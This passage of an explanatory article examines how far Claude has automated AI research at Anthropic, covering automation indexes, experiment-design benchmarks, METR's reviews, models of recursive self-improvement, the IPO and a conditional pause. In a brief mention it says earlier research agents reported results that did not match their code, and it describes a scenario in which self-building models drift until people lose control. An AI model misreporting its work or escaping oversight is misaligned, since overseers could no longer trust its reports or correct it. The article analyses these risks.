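| 3, "collaborates" | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and put the parts together |
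| 4, "leads" | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5, "autonomous" | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

A failure in a nightly data pipeline, which collects and cleans text for training, shows how levels 3, 4 and 5 differ. At level 3, an engineer works out which step failed, asks Claude to rewrite it and then to write a test, puts the pieces together and restarts the pipeline. At level 4, she tells Claude that last night's run failed and asks it to fix the problem. Claude finds and repairs the fault, and she approves the result. At level 5, Claude notices the failure, fixes it and restarts the pipeline before she gets to work. Claude might write the same lines each time, so its share of the code could stay the same while the automation level rises from 3 to 5.

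Anthropic used Claude to apply this scale. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that the company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 entries, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude judge assigned the automation level.

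In August, 26% of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so between 64% and 74% was at level 3. In most of Anthropic's research and development, therefore, people still made the decisions and put the parts together.

The rise from under 1% to 26% looks large partly because the figure counts only work that has reached level 4. Suppose all the work had been at level 3 in February and 26% of it had moved up to level 4 by August. The average level would have risen only from 3 to 3.26. Some tasks may have reached level 4 because engineers changed how they make requests. An engineer who used to give Claude three instructions to repair the pipeline, and now gives it one, has moved the task from level 3 to level 4. That is a real change in who directs the work, but it may be smaller than the jump in the index suggests.

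The 26% also depends on how the tasks are weighted. If all 378 detailed entries counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them, and restarting a failed job would count as much as choosing the next model's design. If tasks were weighted by how often they occur, routine jobs would dominate. Weighting by researchers' hours would count slow, difficult work more heavily, and weighting by importance to the next model might make the result depend mainly on a handful of decisions. Claude probably leads a smaller share of those decisions than of the frequent, routine work, so that last weighting would probably give a figure below 26%.

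Some kinds of research seem easier to hand over to AI than others. According to 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's measurements, safety research used 6% of the company's computing for AI research and development in one week of July, but 12% of the computing for the part that AI led. The AI-led share of computing was therefore about twice as high in safety research as in AI research and development overall. One possible reason is that many safety experiments are small and take few resources to repeat, as in the project on supervising a stronger model.

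The index measures who does the work, not how fast the company makes progress. AP (2026) reported in November that an independent analysis had found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

### How far to trust Claude's ratings

Claude did much of the work being rated, investigated how that work was done, and gave the ratings. It may be too generous to itself, but the records may bias the ratings more. An agent's log lists every command it ran, while a researcher may make an important decision over lunch and write down one sentence about it. Claude would then find plenty of evidence that an AI repaired the data pipeline and almost none of the discussion about which data to collect. Even a fair judge would overrate Claude's part if it had only those records.

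The scale leaves room for disagreement because raters have to decide what counts as "most" of a task or as "close" direction. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective", and its raters had no stake in whether Claude looked capable.

The rise from 1% to 26% is more convincing than the 26% figure itself, as with the success rates for Claude Code sessions. Better records might explain some of the rise, because agents leave more logs as they do more work, but a rise this large probably also means that people handed over much more of the work. The finding that nothing had reached level 5 is probably the most reliable part of the index, since the likely errors would make Claude look more autonomous than it is.

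That finding can hold even though the scheduled agent on the Claude Code team fixed a bug before anyone asked it to, because the index rates kinds of task rather than single tasks. One kind can include many bugs that agents fix alone and many that still need an engineer, so its overall level can be 4 even though some of the repairs would count as level 5.

Anthropic could check the ratings by taking a random sample of the tasks and asking the people who did them to rate them independently. It could also have another company's model judge the same records. According to the Korean summary, outsiders would need a check of this kind and a common method to verify the index. Anthropic plans to place independent evaluators from several organizations inside the company, give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, and have them monitor measurements such as this one.

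### Designing experiments in TasteVal

Researchers outside Anthropic have compared models and human experts at experiment design under more equal conditions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates experiment design from coding by using two agents. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the results, and the tested model then decides what to try next. The human experts used the same coding agent, so being better at programming gave little advantage.

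Jaffe and Sherburn created eight tasks, including selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

The score is based on chip time, so a model scores 2 if it reaches a result in 20 hours that takes the best expert 40. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with an average of 2.3, and an attempt cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert. Opus 5.5 probably beat the experts, but the margin is very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37) because scores varied greatly between tasks and there were only eight tasks.

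Since December 2025, the best models' scores have doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, has doubled only about every 15 months and shows no sign of accelerating. The recent improvement is therefore mostly in how quickly models reach a good result.

In this test, as in Anthropic's, someone had already chosen the problem and a way to score the answer. Jaffe and Sherburn checked how much the scoring method mattered by hiding it on four of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5.0's score fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts never tried the harder version, so they might have done worse too. Still, a real effect is plausible. A researcher who wants to make a model less repetitive has to invent her own measure of repetition, and Claude seems less effective when it has to do that as well.

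Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The strongest experts first measured how much the score changed between runs of the same experiment, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely reran an experiment with different random numbers. In the duplicate-pages example, if identical runs can differ by 6%, a 4% reduction in repetition is no reason to remove the duplicates. A model that doesn't check this can spend days building on an improvement that was only random variation.

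Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' submissions. About 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing one and 8% modified one. None contained a completely new component, but neither did the experts' submissions. With 40 hours of chip time and a clear score to raise, combining known methods may be the sensible approach, so the test gives little evidence about whether models can have original ideas when a problem requires them.

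### Choosing the problem

There is less evidence about deciding what to work on than about any other part of research, mainly because it is hard to score. If a researcher chooses to study duplicate pages and gets a modest improvement, nobody finds out what she would have achieved by studying something else.

*rTaste* (2026) gives agents some of this choice by giving them a published paper and letting them decide what to test. It also cites earlier studies in which research agents often failed to finish their experiments, reported results that didn't match their code, and misjudged whether they had enough evidence. That last problem resembles Fable 5.1's tendency to rely on a single run.

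Anthropic has tried scoring models against researchers' preferences. Its test, TASTE, contains 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the model has to say which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. In an early version of the ratings, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The later version used discussions between the raters and a stricter selection of pairs, and Anthropic estimates that a researcher would agree with its answers 77% of the time.

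Claude Fable 5, the best model in that test, agreed with the researchers 48% of the time when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length. With 92 pairs, 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. The test also doesn't check which proposal would have led to the better result, so a model could disagree with the researchers and be right. But a score like this gives only modest support to Anthropic's suggestion that research taste may be just another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires.

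Newer models have also struggled with work outside such tests. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a trial of six models on real tasks from its own work. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two in its overall ranking of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Epoch AI studies AI rather than training frontier models, so its tasks differ from Anthropic's, but both require someone to decide whether a result is good enough to use.

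## Whether AI progress has sped up and could feed on itself

In its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of its own models, Anthropic estimated in August 2026 that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The estimate measures how much faster AI capabilities advance with AI's help, not Claude's share of the code. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes Anthropic as putting that share only at a "large majority".

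Anthropic was less certain than its public wording suggests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document, which METR staff read, gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and thought Anthropic could have informed readers better by calling the result roughly 2.

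The number matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching its safeguards to its models' abilities. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the policy's threshold for AI research is met if capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The automation of research, rather than more computing power, must also be a plausible cause. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz) quotes Anthropic calling this doubling a potential early warning of a far larger danger, a year of progress equivalent to scaling AI up between a thousand and ten billion times.

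Anthropic judged that its models hadn't reached the threshold, but it was less confident than before because they scored close to the maximum on its most concrete tests. One test, CoBench, still left room for improvement. In it, a model must find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those that Claude Mythos Preview solves reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and the newer Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The best score, 62.8%, went to "Model 2", which Anthropic uses heavily for its own work and had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. All three models scored well below that, but research can go twice as fast without AI replacing anyone.

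### From eight times the code to less than twice the progress

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code and its researchers estimated that their output had quadrupled, but its research sped up less than twofold. These figures can all be true because code is only part of what a researcher produces, and researchers are only part of what moves AI forward. Most of the rest is computing power, because researchers have to test their ideas in experiments on expensive chips.

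The Cobb–Douglas model, which earlier turned code into a researcher's output, can also turn researchers' output into progress:

R = L^a × C^(1 − a)

R is the research speed-up. L is research labour and C is computing power for research, each as a multiple of what the company would have without AI. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters. At a = 0.4, 1% more labour yields about 0.4% more progress. Coding agents use chips and don't supply any, so C is at most 1. With C at 1, fourfold labour gives a speed-up of 4^0.4, or about 1.7.

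The researcher who suspected that duplicate pages were making her model repeat itself shows why. With Claude, she can prepare four experiments in the time she used to need for one, but the company's chips can still train only so many small models a day. She gains by running the most promising of the four, or by finding a way to test the idea with less computing power, but she doesn't get four times as many results.

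Nobody has measured the exponent a precisely. Kwa uses a rough value of 0.55, which comes from Greenblatt. With that value, fourfold labour gives a speed-up of 2.1, which is above Anthropic's threshold of 2, and a speed-up of exactly 2 takes about 3.5 times the labour. Anthropic expected its staff's true gain to be somewhat below fourfold, so a speed-up just under 2 is consistent with this exponent too. Kwa's central estimate of the labour gain from coding agents alone is 2.5-fold, which gives a speed-up of 1.7.

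Even this formula may be too generous, since it lets labour replace computing without limit. A thousand times the labour would make research 16 times as fast on the same chips, at a = 0.4. A stricter version is

R = 1 / (a/L + (1 − a)/C)

With C at 1, this is Amdahl's law again, with computing as the part that doesn't get faster. Quadrupling labour now multiplies the result by only 1.4, and no amount of labour can multiply it by more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

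| Research labour (1 = without AI) | Cobb–Douglas, a = 0.4 | Cobb–Douglas, a = 0.55 | Stricter limit, a = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.7 |

In the most extreme case, every experiment needs a fixed amount of both labour and computing, so a company whose chips are already in full use gains nothing from more labour.

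### METR's objections to the February report

In its previous Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section and reported in May that it agreed with the conclusion, but that the evidence Anthropic presented didn't adequately support it.

Much of that evidence came from a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the coarseness of the questions and their framing, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, Anthropic looked only for full automation. If a company's models improved three times as fast while people still made every important decision, nothing would count as fully automated, but everyone would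 have a third of the time to make each advance safe.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of it automating any key field. Relying on such evidence is reasonable for a model that many people have used for months, but it can't replace a sound assessment before release, which a company needs most when a model is much stronger than the last one.

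Anthropic then revised the section. METR's updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, dropped the complaint about the miscounted answer but still found the conclusion inadequately supported. The August report went further by assessing acceleration directly, and Anthropic gave METR much more access to its data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold when Anthropic wrote that they hadn't.

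### Twice the pace of 2024 and 2025

The fullest outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's benchmark scores, computing, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

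The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A model that gets nearly full marks on older benchmarks can still raise its score on harder ones, so the scale stays useful longer than any single test. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

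Other ways of analysing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the scores of Anthropic's older models understated their abilities, in which case 1.9 overstates the change. Another is that other companies tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make those companies' scores misleading rather than Anthropic's.

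Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. With unreleased internal models included, the steeper slope continues after the jump. Including them gives a better test of acceleration, because a company can hold back a model for months, and the public record then shows when the model was released rather than when the improvement happened.

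METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic likewise didn't credit AI with the jump to Mythos.

Research that is twice as fast as before isn't necessarily twice as fast as it would have been without AI. The 80% figure allows a rough estimate of the difference. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI would then have sped up research by a factor of 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7, which fits Anthropic's claim of less than 2. But this assumes that research without AI would at least have kept its old pace. If discoveries were getting harder to make, the pace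 without AI would have been lower and the speed-up larger. AI was also already in use during the earlier period, and by the end of it Claude was probably writing about half of Anthropic's merged code.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates how much researchers' labour would have to increase to produce the doubling. She assumes that better methods and training compute both raise capabilities, so methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experimental computing matter equally in finding those methods, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She raises the figure to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner at a faster pace, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

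A tenfold gain in labour is much more than the 3.5-fold gain that Kwa's version requires for the same doubling. The difference comes almost entirely from assumptions, and the staff reports are the kind of estimate that METR has found to be too high. Still, METR's central figure is hard to reconcile with the strictest view of how much computing limits research, because at a = 0.4 the stricter formula allows a speed-up of at most 1.7, and only with unlimited labour. Either computing limits research less than that formula assumes, or the true speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range.

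Readers can't settle this from the published evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help its competitors, which is believable for data on how it trains its models. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But the public has the index and its wide range without the reasons for the 80%, and METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

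### Longer tasks and higher scores

METR's measure of task length also suggests faster progress. Anthropic reported in June that the length of task the best models can complete in about half of their attempts now doubles roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. The earlier rate multiplies the length by about 3.3 in a year, and the newer rate multiplies it by about 8.

The Claude models that Anthropic chose to illustrate the trend don't show it speeding up further as Claude took over the coding. The length of the tasks they could complete doubled about four and a half times in the year to March 2025, but only three times in the following year. This comparison uses only three models, so a single lucky or unlucky score could change it. But it suggests that much of the faster trend began when Claude was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code.

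Task length is also becoming harder to use as a measure of progress. METR put Mythos Preview's task length at 16 hours or more, the upper end of what METR's tests could measure. Once a model can do almost every task in a test, further progress hardly shows in the results, however fast it is.

The public version of the Epoch Capabilities Index covers models from all companies. Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which put it above the earlier trend. The previous leader, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 169, and five points is about four months of progress at the old rate. A single release can score above the trend without the overall pace increasing, so this is weaker evidence of acceleration than METR's comparison, which uses a year of Anthropic's models.

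### Google's steadier trend

By contrast, Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory that competes with Anthropic, reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing and organisational investment.

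This comparison is the clearest case against inferring a research speed-up from the share of code AI writes. Two companies can both hand most of their coding to AI, and one finds its progress doubling while the other finds no change. Google DeepMind also found that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. If its engineers supervise more closely than Anthropic's, they may save less time on each change. The two companies also used different indexes, and each defined its own.

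Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, sounded more confident the following month. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in the loose sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). AI may have started to contribute more in the weeks between, or he may have meant that AI helps the company release models more often, which could happen without the index rising any faster. The October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers, because an interview provides no measurements to test either explanation.

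Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that better algorithms, more than larger training runs, have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. That is a reason to expect more from research labour. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates of their training compute have usually been too high.

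If that is right, most progress comes from work that Claude can help with, such as finding a cheaper way to train a model. But Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Training the final model may take a modest number of chips, while the hundreds of experiments that lead to it take many more. Kaplan's account therefore weakens the argument that progress depends on ever larger training runs, but computing would still limit how many experiments researchers can run.

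### When each improvement helps find the next

Even if research becomes twice as fast, progress will keep getting faster only if each improvement helps researchers enough to bring the next one sooner. Better models help because they make better research assistants, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. For example, a researcher can remove the duplicate pages from her training data only once, and after that she has to look for something less obvious.

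Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the world, uses a number called r to assess whether AI progress could feed on itself. The threshold for this is r = 1, where r is the number of times AI software doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Software doubles when better methods let the same chips do twice as much useful work.

To see why, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Whenever software doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort arrives twice as fast. At r = 1, the next doubling of software needs twice as much new effort as the last one, and therefore takes the same time. At r = 2, it needs only 1.4 times as much new effort, so it takes about 0.7 times as long. At r = 0.5, it needs four times as much and takes twice as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the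 next three go like this:

| Doubling of AI software | Months needed at r = 2 | Months needed at r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 96 |

Full automation is not enough for runaway progress. Even with AI doing all the work, software takes 15 years to become 16 times as efficient if r = 0.5, compared with two and a half years if r = 2.

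The starting speed matters too. A thousandfold improvement, the bottom of the range that worries Anthropic, is ten doublings, which would take about 40 months at r = 2. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, which means it doubles every four to five months. At that starting speed, ten doublings would take about 15 months. The doublings can't continue forever, because there must be some limit to how much useful work a chip can do.

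The need for computing power to run experiments makes the threshold harder to reach. In the Cobb–Douglas formula with a = 0.4, twice as many AI researchers on the same chips produce only 1.3 times as much research. At r = 2, each doubling then needs 1.4 times as much effort as the last one, and the effort arrives 1.3 times as fast, so the doubling takes about 7% longer. Progress gradually slows, whereas it would have accelerated without the computing constraint. At a = 0.55, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. In this model, progress accelerates only if r multiplied by a exceeds 1.

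Whether AI progress could feed on itself may depend on a small difference between two numbers that nobody has measured well. Companies also keep buying chips, which speeds up progress whatever the value of r. Kwa estimates that computing power triples every year, enough to multiply research input by about 1.6 annually with no extra labour.

METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. But a year of faster progress can't show whether the acceleration will compound. Agents could instead have raised the pace of research just once, by taking over the easy part, and the first year would look much the same either way.

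### Three futures and Clark's forecast

The three futures in Anthropic's June report differ in how far this loop gets. In the first, the trend stalls because seemingly exponential growth turns out to be the early part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. More training might not produce good research judgement, in which case the field would need an idea as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Chips or electricity could also run short. Even if progress stalls, Anthropic expects that a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000 with existing models.

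Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has started to level off. That suggests a stall hasn't already begun, but it is only weak evidence against a later one, because growth that follows an S-curve also looks exponential before it slows.

In the second future, AI does most of the development while people choose the direction and judge the results. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this future. It imagines organisations of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, with the pace limited by the steps AI hasn't sped up, such as human code review. This future doesn't require r to be above 1, because efficiency can keep growing for a long time without accelerating.

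In the third scenario, AI systems design and build their own successors. The pace depends on computing power and on how quickly the systems find better methods, while people mostly oversee and check the work. Anthropic is least sure what would happen to safety here. The models might solve problems of alignment (making AI systems pursue what people want) that researchers haven't solved, or small flaws in today's models could grow as each model builds the next, until people lose control of the models.

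Jack Clark, the report's co-author, had already estimated a chance of more than 60% that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May. His forecast leaves up to a 40% chance that this happens later or never, so it doesn't contradict the report's statement that recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable.

Others expect it sooner. Mowshowitz cites Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation index, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The index is weak evidence for this forecast, because none of the work had become fully autonomous by August, and the last few tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

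Clark's date seems possible, but Anthropic's forecasts have run early before. Even at Anthropic, AI didn't write 90% of code until about a year after Amodei's latest deadline, and writing code was easier to automate than deciding which model to build. Even if Clark is right and a model trains its successor in 2028, not much may happen next. If the model takes a year, uses the same recipe as the people before it and produces a slightly better model, r could still be well below 1.

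The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, has warned that people may understand less of AI research as AI does more of it, and that faster progress leaves them less time to notice a problem and step in. The group also sees automated AI research as a possible source of strategic surprise, because governments may not find out how far it has gone inside private companies. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's different results make that easy to believe, since an outsider who knew only that AI wrote most of the code at both companies could not have guessed them.

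### Computing, data and judgement

Sceptics about a runaway loop usually argue first that limited computing power would slow it. Ideas that work in a small model often fail in a large one, so researchers have to test the important ones in large experiments, each of which occupies many chips for a long time. A thousand AI researchers would get little more done than ten if they all had to wait for the same chips.

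The reply is that better researchers get more out of each chip, because they can abandon a failing run early or answer the same question with a smaller experiment. TasteVal gives this some support, since Claude Opus 5.5 reached good results with less than half the chip time of the best human experts. Kaplan's account of algorithms also supports it. But the tasks in TasteVal were small, and although Anthropic's agents did very well at supervising a stronger model, the method they found didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Limited computing probably won't stop the speed-up, but it is the best reason to expect a smaller one than the labour figures suggest.

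Training data is a less obvious limit. A model can learn to code from millions of attempts because a test shows within seconds whether each one worked. Finding out whether a research programme was a good idea may take six months, and the result is a single example, with no record of what the alternatives would have achieved. Models might therefore keep improving at well-specified tasks while staying mediocre at open-ended research. METR's finding of a doubled pace is compatible with this, because it covers well-specified tasks.

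AI companies can answer that models now help to make their own training data, and Anthropic uses Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for that. Anthropic can also turn past work into exercises, much as CoBench does with old problems. This works best when someone already knows the right answer. If no one has investigated a question, the model that writes the exercise can't reliably grade the answers, and its mistakes can end up in the next model.

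Judgement is the hardest limit to assess. An experienced researcher may distrust a result because the curve is too smooth, without being able to say exactly what is wrong. People learn such tacit knowledge by working with others, and little of it is written down for a model to read. Anthropic replies that most progress is incremental and needs little judgement. It adds that models have picked up other skills that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

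The comparison with jokes is only partly convincing, because anyone can tell straight away whether an explanation makes sense. CoBench tests something closer to a researcher's judgement, and Model 2 scored eight percentage points higher on it than Mythos Preview, but Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had also already noticed every problem in the test, decided it was worth solving and solved it.

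## The stock-market listing, the call for a pause and the charge of marketing

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. This was its first formal step towards selling shares to the public. Three days later, the company published its report, which said that Claude wrote most of its code and that the world should be able to pause the development of such systems.

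### From the draft to the first day of trading

The draft leaked in late September. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, described its financial figures and its warnings about AI. Anthropic filed the S-1 publicly on 26 October and began its roadshow, the round of presentations to investors, on 10 November. The 15 days between them are the minimum for a company that starts with a confidential draft, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November, and the SEC declared the registration effective the next day.

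Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The next day, Anthropic (2026) reported that it and some existing shareholders had sold about $93.5 billion of shares at $83 each, with about $91.6 billion going to the company. Seven chip and technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, put Anthropic's value at its debut at $1.5 trillion.

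### What Claude's share is worth to an investor

Claude Code is one of Anthropic's main products. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies, called it Anthropic's moat, or protection against competitors, and credited it with $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue. Anthropic's total revenue from coding is higher, because many programmers use Claude through other companies' tools.

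Non-coding users of Claude's enterprise version spend much less, averaging under $75 a month, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). By comparison, the median researcher at OpenAI used about $600 of coding agents a day in late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. Few customers will match spending inside an AI company, but the chart shows why investors watch how much code people hand over to agents.

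Anthropic's own programmers show customers how much code Claude can write. They are demanding users with plenty of alternatives, so if they let Claude write nearly all their code, other companies may try the same. The effect on revenue could be large because about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage (Kedrosky, 2026, *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*).

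A rise in Claude's share of a customer's code from 20% to 90% would mean 36 times as much code from Claude if the customer's programmers kept writing as much as before. The customer's bill would rise by less than that, since its programmers would write less and the price of using AI models keeps falling. Kedrosky expects growth to slow as the coding era ends. But investors who believe other companies will follow Anthropic have a reason to pay more for its shares.

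In a roadshow video for investors, which Willison transcribed, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown described "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company train an equally good model with less computing. A fourfold multiplier would reduce the computing a model needs from 100 units to 25, and a second would reduce it to about 6. The video presents these discoveries as an advantage that rivals will find hard to copy and that could grow faster "as we approach recursive self-improvement", when Claude would find multipliers by itself.

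Its example of what Claude can already do is a move to a new kind of chip, made by AMD. Such a move used to take dozens of engineers months. Anthropic says its Mythos model got Claude running on the AMD chips in three days, with almost no human help, and wrote or converted nearly all the kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on a chip.

### The option to pause

In June, Anthropic described recursive self-improvement mainly as something the world might need time to prepare for. Nolan (2026) wrote the next day that the company was "urging an industrywide pause", but in the report, Favaro and Clark only wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. They thought a credible pause needed systems that would let each developer check that the others had stopped, and these don't exist yet. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or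 pause if such systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Favaro and Clark write that one company could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it would mostly change who is in front. If company A is three months ahead of company B and stops work for a year, B reaches A's level after three months and then takes the lead. The best AI stops improving for only those three months. If everyone near the frontier stops for the same year, it stops improving for twelve. A lone pause therefore delays progress by roughly the length of the company's lead, and it could make things worse if B is less careful than A.

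This argument is weaker if B depends on A. Rivals that learn from A's published methods, or train on what A's models write, would also slow down for a while. A leading company that gave up its lead might also start the public debate that Favaro and Clark say a lone pause wouldn't create. Both effects are guesses because nobody has tried this, and A would lose a lot by testing them.

Checking a joint pause would be hard. The report cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles and let inspectors confirm it. Inspectors can find a missile silo, but a data centre secretly training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions and uses the same chips. Whoever cheated could come out of the pause in the lead. Favaro and Clark add that agreements of this kind took decades to build,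 and that the parties would need to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides disputes, which they leave open.

In June, Anthropic said only that it "expected" to stop under conditions that nobody could yet meet, so its offer did not require it to do anything at the time. Its position was much the same in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will host outside evaluators unilaterally, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

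The new shareholders probably couldn't stop Anthropic from pausing. According to the cover of the S-1, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board.

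Money is a bigger obstacle. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, compared with $131 billion on hand before the listing. If Anthropic paused alone, it could go on selling its existing models, but customers would leave as rivals released better ones, and it would still have to pay for chips. If its rivals paused too, none would have a better model to offer, so the pause would cost Anthropic far less, whatever its reasons for proposing it.

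### Critics of the report and the filing

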